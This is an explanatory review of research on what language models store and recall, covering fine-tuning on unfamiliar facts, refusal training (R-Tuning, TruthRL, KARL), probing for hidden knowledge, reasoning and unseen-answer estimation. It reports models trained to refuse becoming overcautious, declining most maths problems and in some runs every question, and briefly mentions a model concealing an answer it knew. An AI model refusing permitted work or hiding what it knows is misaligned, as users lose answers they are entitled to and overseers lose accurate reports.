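Labels that described only one batch of samples would be of limited interest. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether theirs also predict what happens during *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples.

The researchers trained PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the proportion of Unknown facts from none to all. The test questions were about different people, places and things from the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before this training. Training continued for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model had learned every example.

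The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. It reached its best test accuracy after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the Unknown examples hardly changed the results. As the model learned more of them, it got more of the test questions wrong.

A simple formula describes the pattern fairly well. If $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, then

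$$\text{test accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Actual accuracy with such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

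After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its earlier training did not support. They did not determine whether it had also lost the original facts.

The category of known fact also mattered. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. The model apparently needed some training on facts it recalled unreliably.

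The test results also support the Unknown label. None of the models trained on a single category answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. If SliCK had often labelled facts Unknown when the model could recall them, models trained on similar questions should have answered more of them correctly.

These results all come from one model, and Unknown facts might differ from known ones in ways other than being new. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught some of these facts to a small Qwen model, so they knew without sampling which facts were new to it. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which every fact of one kind, such as the universities, was new. Its accuracy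 on the facts of that kind it had already learned fell by more than half.

The harm was much smaller when the training set still contained some known facts of the same kind, and adding a few known facts near the end of training also reduced it. Dang and colleagues also ran their key experiments on three other models. Their results make it more likely that novelty itself causes the harm, although the proportion of new facts seems to matter less than Gekhman and colleagues' formula implies.

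A medical experiment shows that sampling can also predict which individual facts a model will learn. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B the codes for 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease. The code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, they drew 50 samples per term at a temperature of 1 and recorded whether any gave the right code. Lucky guesses are a minor concern, because picking at random from the catalogue's 18,961 entries would produce the right code in 50 attempts only about 0.3% of the time.

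The model learned 98.4% of the terms for which at least one sample had been correct, taking 2.9 epochs on average. It learned 69.7% of the other terms, taking 11.4 epochs on average. Among the terms with at least one correct sample, those with 10% or more of their samples correct took about one epoch, and the rest took 3.4.

Rare terms are also harder to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often each term and code appeared in the medical literature and how many diseases the catalogue linked to the term. After this adjustment, a term with at least one correct sample was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned in a given epoch as a term with none. They call having a correct sample the strongest predictor, but the number of linked diseases was almost as strong (a ratio of 2.4 for each standard deviation). Looking up that number takes far less work than drawing 50 samples,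 so a developer might reasonably start with it.

Sampling was most informative about codes that the researchers left out of training. In a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, the model began to give the right code for 22 of 379 terms it had not practised. Nearly all of these gains were among the roughly 40 terms for which a sample had already been correct. Training had probably made an existing but less likely answer the most likely one. But earlier correct samples did not detectably protect a fact against later loss. Of the 43 codes that the model gave correctly before training, it got 24 wrong at some point afterwards. The main protection against such losses was being in the training set.

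### Deciding when a model should answer

Labels like these could help a model avoid questions it will get wrong. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a simple system for this, called a *router*. It draws one sample and, if that sample is correct, draws a second and returns it. Otherwise, it declines to answer. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, this cut wrong answers from 90.3% of all questions to 1.6%, while correct answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%.

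The gate checks the first sample against the answer key, which a deployed system would not have. The simulation therefore shows what a router could achieve with a nearly perfect way of telling right samples from wrong ones, and even then the gate loses about one correct answer in five. A real gate would have to rely on something like agreement between samples or an internal classifier (a small model that reads the main model's activations), and would presumably let many more errors through.

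Developers can avoid the problem by using the key only during training. The model then has to learn to recognise which questions it is likely to get wrong.

Meta used a similar method for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It took passages from the original training data and had the model write a factual question about each, then answer each question several times. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta used these refusals in its further training. The method therefore targets facts that appeared in the training data but that the model could not reliably produce. The report cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that further training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

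Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of such refusals. In the training set that was half Unknown, they replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model declined some questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

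*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early method of this type. Its main version keeps the correct answer to every training question and teaches the model to say whether it is sure. Another version replaces the answers to questions the model is uncertain about with refusals. Later papers use a version like this for comparison.

Those comparisons suggest that training on fixed refusals can make a model far too cautious. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew 256 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it to say "I don't know" when all of them were wrong. On four sets of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. The refusals spread to grade-school mathematics, where the trained model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%.

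TruthRL itself uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model draws a group of answers to each training question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

The expected reward for answering is positive only if $p$ is above one half, so the reward favours declining whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. On the same four question sets, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Correct answers fell more for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

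The researchers also combined this reward with the labels from the 256 samples, giving the model an extra reward for declining to answer questions it had always got wrong. This did slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model changes during training.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by relabelling each question every time the model trains on it. If any of the model's sampled answers is correct, the method treats the question as one the model can answer and penalises declining as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is correct, it rewards declining.

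KARL also tries to avoid what Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. TruthRL's reward favours the refusals in all these groups, and in some runs the model soon declined every question. It then stopped learning, because all its responses earned the same reward. KARL therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, only correct answers earn a reward on half of the training questions, which encourages the model to keep trying. The second stage applies the full rule to every question.

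Gao and colleagues compared the methods on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (told to decline if unsure) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |

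KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many wrong ones. But the untrained model is an easy baseline, because training on these questions improves accuracy anyway. The model rewarded only for correct answers got 56.3% right, so KARL gave up 13.6 points of correct answers to avoid 27 points of wrong ones. The second stage of training also reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 42.7%, so the paper's claim that this stage converts errors into refusals "without sacrificing accuracy" is too strong.

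KARL's rule helps explain why models trained with it decline less often than models trained with TruthRL's reward. If a model recalls a fact in a tenth of its samples, a group of eight samples will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time. KARL would discourage declining in those groups, even though the model would usually be wrong if it answered.

The better method depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, at 26.0 (42.7 − 16.7) against 23.4 (34.9 − 11.5). TruthRL's reward scores higher once the harm is more than 1.5 times the good. KARL might therefore be the better choice for a quiz app, and TruthRL's reward might be better for a pharmacy.

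A model can learn to look up an answer instead of declining to give one. In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained models to search when their score on a question was low. They compared two scores, the share of sampled answers that were correct and a measure of how consistent the samples were. With labels based on the correct share, Llama-3.1-8B searched for 42.3% of the test questions and got 91.1% right, compared with 62.5% without search and 95.8% when it searched for every question.

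The model trained on labels based on consistency did worse. It searched for only 25.1% of the questions and got 77.0% right. After subtracting 0.4 points for each percentage point of searches, its score was 67.0, compared with 74.2 for the model trained on the correct share. It also scored slightly below an untrained model that searched whenever its samples disagreed too much (69.0). This is probably because consistency labels mark a question as known when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, which trains the model not to search for the answer.

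## Facts a model stores but does not produce

The labels in these schemes describe what a model produces, so "unknown" does not necessarily mean "never learned". Even a thousand wrong answers in a row cannot show whether the model has no record of a fact or has one that the question does not elicit. Researchers have looked for such hidden facts in other ways, such as showing the model the right answer or giving it back the text it probably learned from.

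### Ranking answers the model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each, drawing 1,000 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. Such questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong.

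The researchers then asked whether the model could still tell the right answer from the wrong ones. They define knowledge as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. If $A$ is the set of right answers to a question $q$, $W$ is the set of wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$, then

$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\bigr]$$

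The term in the sum is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The candidates are the model's own samples, plus the right answer from the answer key if the model never gave it.

The value of $K$ depends on where the scores come from. Expressed knowledge uses scores calculated from the token probabilities, such as the probability that the model generates an answer, or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked. Internal knowledge uses a classifier that takes the model's activations after it has processed the question and a candidate answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct.

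One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The scores below come from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
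| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| $K$ | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. In the first column, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three pairs are ranked correctly. Adjusting the probabilities for length lowers the count to two of eight, or 0.25. In the second column, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. The classifier ranks all eight pairs correctly, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

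Across the three models, internal knowledge exceeded the best measure of expressed knowledge by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best measure of expressed knowledge ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the classifier ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was much better at judging answers than at generating them. Asking a model to judge candidate answers can therefore reveal some of what sampling misses, without access to its activations.

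On 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer, but the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. The share is 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no sample was right in any wording and the model gave the answer in the key a probability below 1%. That 7.2% is about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. A random ranking of the right answer and 100 different wrong ones would put the right one first about 1% of the time.

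Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among the samples. A single answer at temperature zero was right 21.2% of the time, and the most common of 1,000 samples was right 22.0% of the time. Choosing the sample with the highest classifier score raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32.0%. But the samples included a right answer on 44% of the questions, so on about a fifth of all questions the highest-scoring sample was wrong even though another sample was right. The researchers suggest that many of these right answers were lucky guesses.

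### Does the classifier read knowledge or add it?

A trained classifier's success may partly reflect what it learned in training, so it does not automatically show that the model knows the answer. The classifier can't have memorised the test facts, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and, for marriages, also removed people who appeared on the other side of a couple in the test. Halving the training set made almost no difference. The classifier is linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of the activations, and any information it uses to prefer one candidate spouse to another must already be in them.

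The model's activations may not contain the fact itself. If a model has learned only that a composer lived in nineteenth-century Norway, its activations might favour any Norwegian name from the period. If most of the wrong candidates lacked such a name, the composer's spouse would rank first even if the model had not stored the marriage. The design reduces this risk because the wrong candidates are the model's own guesses, which presumably fit what it knows about the composer. The researchers also trained the classifier on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, using questions the model had answered correctly. This taught the classifier to compare answers rather than to recognise questions that are easy for the model.

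The wording of the answers might also give clues about which ones are correct. In the Volvo example, a rule that favours any answer sharing a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly. That rule would be of little use for record labels or authors, but there could be other clues. For instance, the right answers come from Wikidata and follow its style, while the model wrote the wrong ones. All the comparison scores in *Inside-Out* come from the model's token probabilities, so they might not expose such a shortcut.

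Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that, for generated answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat classifiers trained on activations. They also asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were false, yet a classifier could separate the true conclusions from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of that hidden ability was visible in the output probabilities. The score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no", but the gap was generally larger for true conclusions (an AUROC of 0.89), and shifting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

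A bad threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other, which a threshold doesn't affect. The text features are a more serious concern, though Villuri and colleagues worked with logic problems and mazes rather than facts about people and products.

A more direct test is to remove the knowledge and see whether the signal disappears. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) did this with a different method, which uses a model's activations to identify the candidate answer it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed high when the model concealed an answer it knew. After *unlearning*, a type of training meant to erase particular knowledge, recognition fell to its level for a question the model had never been able to answer. This shows that internal signals can depend on the knowledge itself,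 but not that the classifier in *Inside-Out* would pass the same test. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that the models store some facts that never appeared in their sampled answers, but a much rougher estimate of how many.

### Supplying the first token

Researchers can also test for stored facts without a classifier, by giving the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began a model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model complete it. For "Volvo Buses", the hint might be "Vol". They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the hint would give away the whole answer.

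The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Among models that got more than a few questions right without it, the share was between 40% and 50%, even for the largest. Starting the response with a random token lowered accuracy, so it matters that the first token is the right one.

But the right first token also gives the model information about the answer. A model that stored nothing about the B58 could still complete "Vol" correctly if it had learned which vehicle makers' names start that way. To separate recognition from this kind of help, Sok and colleagues compared the right start with wrong starts that suited the same type of answer and that the model rated equally likely. The models continued the right start more confidently, even when it was not among their own top candidates, but they seldom found it without help. Trying different first characters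 without consulting the answer key improved accuracy little, because the models still ranked their own wrong start higher.

This helps explain how a stored answer can be missing from 1,000 samples. If the first token is very unlikely, sampling almost never produces it, so the rest of the name almost never becomes likely. However, the hint worked least well on these answers. It corrected under a third of the errors when the model had ranked the right first token below the top thousand, compared with about two thirds when the token had ranked second to fifth.

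### Restoring the original text

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. To check whether a model encodes a fact, they give it far more than one token, showing it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. One passage describes Love and Money, a band formed in Glasgow in 1985. It names three founders who had played in an earlier band, Friends Again, and stops after "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end of it.

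The recall tests omit the passage. Two differently worded questions ask who the bassist is, and two *reverse questions* ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. A model again passes a question only if more than half of its graded answers are right.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall 25% to 33%. These models were among the strongest when tested, though newer ones have since replaced them. Among the much smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. In larger models, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

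Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the rules of the test. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, independently of the others, with or without the passage. It would then pass at least one of two questions for 99% of the facts and all four for only 66%. These figures resemble the published ones, even though the passage makes no difference in this hypothetical case. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which would shrink the effect. A fairer test would compare pass rates on a single question with and without the passage.

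For the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as not known were counted that way only because the model failed the reverse questions. For example, a model could name a band's bassist but fail to name the band when given the bassist's name. GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

Other results fit the idea that recall is the harder step. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones. A model that had learned the link in only one direction should have struggled with reverse questions even when given options.

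A more basic question is whether the passage helps the model recall the answer or infer it. The passage on Love and Money gives a city, a year, an instrument and three colleagues. A model that had read about Glasgow's musicians but never about this band might have only a few bassists to choose from. The researchers excluded answers that seemed easy to guess, but they also required the passage to leave only one possible answer, which favours passages full of clues.

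Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off in the encoding tasks to discourage inference, and the smallest Gemma model's failures show that the passages don't simply give away the answers. But a large model could still make a quick, well-informed guess, and large models are better at both guessing and storing facts. Researchers could test for this with a control like those described earlier, by giving a model similar passages about events after its training. Its success rate would show how often it can guess correctly from the clues alone.

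Until then, 95% to 98% is more likely to be too high than too low. The encoding tasks can miss stored facts, but only 2% to 5% of the facts are left, so correcting for those misses could raise the figure by at most 5 points. Inference could account for considerably more than 5 points of the figure.

### What reasoning brings back

Reasoning also helps a model recall stored facts, and it doesn't require an answer key or the original passage. The benefit is surprising because a question about a spouse or a record label has no intermediate steps to work through.

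In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models in which reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 on the same four topics as *Inside-Out*, drew 100 samples per question in each mode, and calculated pass@k for every $k$ up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The advantage was often larger at high $k$, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled. Reasoning did not help more on questions marked as needing several steps than on simple ones, although fewer than 100 questions were marked this way.

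Some of the improvement at high $k$ could be luck, if reasoning leads a model to consider more possibilities. Two results count against luck as the main explanation. Accuracy on single answers also improved, which wider guessing alone would not achieve. Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across the eight samples with reasoning than without it. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only when prompted to, instead answered more questions correctly at least once with reasoning, but fewer reliably.

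To find out what in the reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced it with filler. They deleted what Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, put "Let me think." in its place, repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The table shows how often a single answer was right. (The last three rows leave out a few questions for which the researchers lacked suitable samples, 25 in one set and 39 in the other.)

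| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | Other set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that states at least one fact | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning in which every stated fact is true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

By this measure, filler provided most of the benefit of reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less than the full-length filler, so the effect doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Filler probably helps because the model performs more computation as it processes more tokens, regardless of their content. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

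The gap between filler and real reasoning grew with more samples per question, so the content of the reasoning must matter as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had stated while reasoning, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while filler of the same length recovered much less. For example, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when it had a list of the first nine.

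The list of kings narrows down the answer, so some of this benefit may come from elimination rather than memory. But the list doesn't include the name Birendra, so the model still had to supply it. In other cases, the right answer could have remained in the context as part of an unrelated statement. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler.

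The model answered wrongly more often when its reasoning contained false facts. When everything it had stated was true, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 71.1% on the other set. When at least one statement was false, it was right 26.4% and 32.2% of the time. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false statements and wrong answers. Among responses to the same question, the gap was smaller, but responses with only true statements were still right more often. The researchers did not plant the false facts themselves, so the comparison does not prove that false facts cause the errors.

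The checks behind the last row of the table used web search. They show how much better the model could do if it avoided false statements, which it cannot currently do alone because it cannot tell which of its statements are true as it reasons.

### Missing or out of reach

The study of 791,060 facts about Arab culture seems to contradict all this. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the facts labelled unknown are missing, rather than stored and hard to extract, because for nearly all of them, none of the eight samples contained the right answer.

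Reasoning did little to change their results. With reasoning on, the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. More than three quarters of the facts in each language remained unknown. Longer reasoning brought rapidly diminishing returns. When the researchers raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 of the facts, the results were:

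| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

The figures for high effort probably overstate the model's performance a little, because the researchers excluded the roughly 16% of cases in which the model ran out of space before it answered. They also found that two of the three reasoning models wrote about twice as much on facts they did not know as on facts they did. Nearly all of the writing on unknown facts came before a wrong answer, though this is partly due to how an unknown fact was defined.

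None of this shows that the facts are missing. Eight samples can easily miss a fact that a model recalls only occasionally, and *Inside-Out* found signs that a model knew facts it had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. As a second argument, Aijaz and colleagues report that a classifier could tell known facts from unknown ones by the model's activations before it began to answer, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. But a model that has stored a fact and is about to fail to recall it might well have the same activations as one that never learned it. The researchers acknowledge that the model may either not have stored the facts or be permanently unable to extract them, and say the distinction makes no practical difference.

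That goes too far, because developers can fix some failures to extract a fact. They might bring out a stored fact with reasoning, a better prompt or further training, whereas a model that doesn't store the fact needs a search tool or new data.

The studies are also less opposed than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different models on different facts and asked for different evidence.

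| Study | Facts | Models | Evidence that a fact is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside-Out* | Spouses, authors, products, record labels | Three, 7 to 9 billion parameters | A classifier ranks the right answer first |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,150 from Wikipedia introductions | 13, from 1 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | The model answers when given the original passage |
| *Thinking to Recall* | SimpleQA Verified and the *Inside-Out* topics | Two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B | The answer appears within 100 samples with reasoning |
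| Aijaz and colleagues | 791,060 obscure ones from Arabic Wikipedia | Five, 8 to 120 billion parameters | The answer appears within eight samples |

The effect of reasoning looks similar relative to each model's starting accuracy. On single answers in Arabic, reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 8.5% to 11.9%, a relative improvement of 40%. On SimpleQA Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9%, a relative improvement of 35%. Gemma's gain was smaller in percentage points (3.4 versus 7.3) mainly because it started lower.

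Training can improve a model's reasoning about facts, but it too seems to help least where the model's initial accuracy is lowest. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20B for answering TriviaQA questions correctly after reasoning about them. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On the much harder SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The trained model's reasoning did not look noticeably better to a human reader, and often the model just reached the right answer sooner.

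The results for smaller models point the same way. In *Inside-Out*, the classifier ranked the right answer first for only about one in eight of the questions that a model had got wrong 1,000 times. A better classifier might find more, but nothing in the study suggests that most of those answers were stored. The largest Gemma 3 model had encoding failures on nearly a quarter of the facts in WikiProfile, even though those facts are fairly prominent. Models of that size may well never have learned most of a very large collection of obscure facts about Arab culture.

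Calderon and colleagues can therefore claim that large models often fail to produce facts from Wikipedia that they can supply in a more familiar context, and Aijaz and colleagues can claim that mid-sized open models seldom produce obscure facts, with or without reasoning. Neither claim covers the facts and models in the other study. The collection of Arab facts includes the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer to each question, so a researcher could take the facts that Gemma-4-12B never got right, cut off each article just before the answer, and measure how often the model supplies it. This experiment would do much to connect the two results.

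## Estimating what has not yet appeared in the samples

The tests so far cover only facts that the question writers thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (2026) calls this an availability bias and proposes judging models on what they produce in response to open-ended requests. A researcher might ask a model to name 20 theorems, repeat the request thousands of times and count the different theorems. New ones may still be appearing when the researcher stops, and statisticians have ways of estimating how many more would appear with further sampling.

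### Counting what appeared once

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 20 times to name one theorem.

| Theorem | Times named |
|---|---|
| Pythagorean theorem | 9 |
| Fermat's last theorem | 4 |
| Bayes' theorem | 2 |
| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | 2 |
| Three others | 1 each |

To estimate the chance that the next answer will be a theorem that isn't in the table, we can count how many of the 20 answers would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. Only the three theorems named once would have been new, so the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. I. J. Good published this method, called the *Good–Turing* estimate, in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came from work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

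The same idea applies to the answers to a single question. McCabe and colleagues divide the number of different meanings seen by the estimated probability that the next answer is one of them. Here that gives 7/0.85, or about eight theorems in all. For the lighthouse question, no year appeared only once, so the estimated total is just the three years already seen. (The true total may well be higher, since small samples miss rare answers.)

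Estimating how many new items a larger sample would contain is harder. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* how the problem arose in the 1940s. After two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. A formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956 alternately adds and subtracts these counts to give an estimate of 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

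To see why this works, suppose that a species turns up $\lambda$ times on average in the first period, and that the second period is $t$ times as long. If catches are independent, the probability of missing the species in the first period and catching it in the second is

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-t\lambda})=t\,\lambda e^{-\lambda}-t^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda}+\dots$$

Here $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ is the probability of catching the species exactly once in the first period, and $\frac{\lambda^2}{2}e^{-\lambda}$ is the probability of catching it exactly twice. If we sum over all species and replace the summed probabilities with the observed counts, we get the estimate $t n_1-t^2 n_2+t^3 n_3-\dots$, where $n_s$ is the number of species seen exactly $s$ times.

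For the next 20 answers in the theorem example, $t=1$ and the estimate is 3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 1 new theorem. For the next 40, $t=2$ and the estimate is 6 − 8 − 16 + 512 = 494, which is impossible for only 40 answers. The 512 comes from the Pythagorean theorem, whose nine appearances provide almost no information about rare theorems. When $t>1$, the formula needs to give such counts less weight.

### KnowSum

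Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, adapted these methods to language models. (Xiang Li, the lead author, is neither of the Lis mentioned earlier.) Their procedure, called KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Send the model the same request many times, in separate queries.
2. Check the responses against an outside source and discard the invalid ones.
3. Split lists into single items and merge different names for the same item.
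4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items would appear in $t$ times as many further queries, and add this to the number already seen.

The last step uses a smoothed formula that Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted devised in the 1970s to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew:

$$\hat N_{\text{unseen}}(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{k}h_s n_s,\qquad h_s=-(-t)^s\,\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right]$$

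Here $h_s$ is the weight given to items seen $s$ times, and the formula ignores items seen more than $k$ times. $\mathrm{Bin}(k,\frac{1}{t+1})$ is the number of successes in $k$ independent trials, each with success probability $\frac{1}{t+1}$. The probability that this number reaches $s$ falls quickly as $s$ rises, which offsets the growth of $t^s$.

Li and colleagues asked nine models for 20 theorem names at a time and encouraged them to include rare ones. They accepted a name if they found it on Wikipedia, in a database of mathematics publications or on ProofWiki, a collection of proofs. They also asked for lists of 50 diseases and matched the names against the Human Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. They report making 30,000 requests for theorems and 3,000 for diseases, all at a temperature of 1, and they set $t$ to 100.

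| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
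| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
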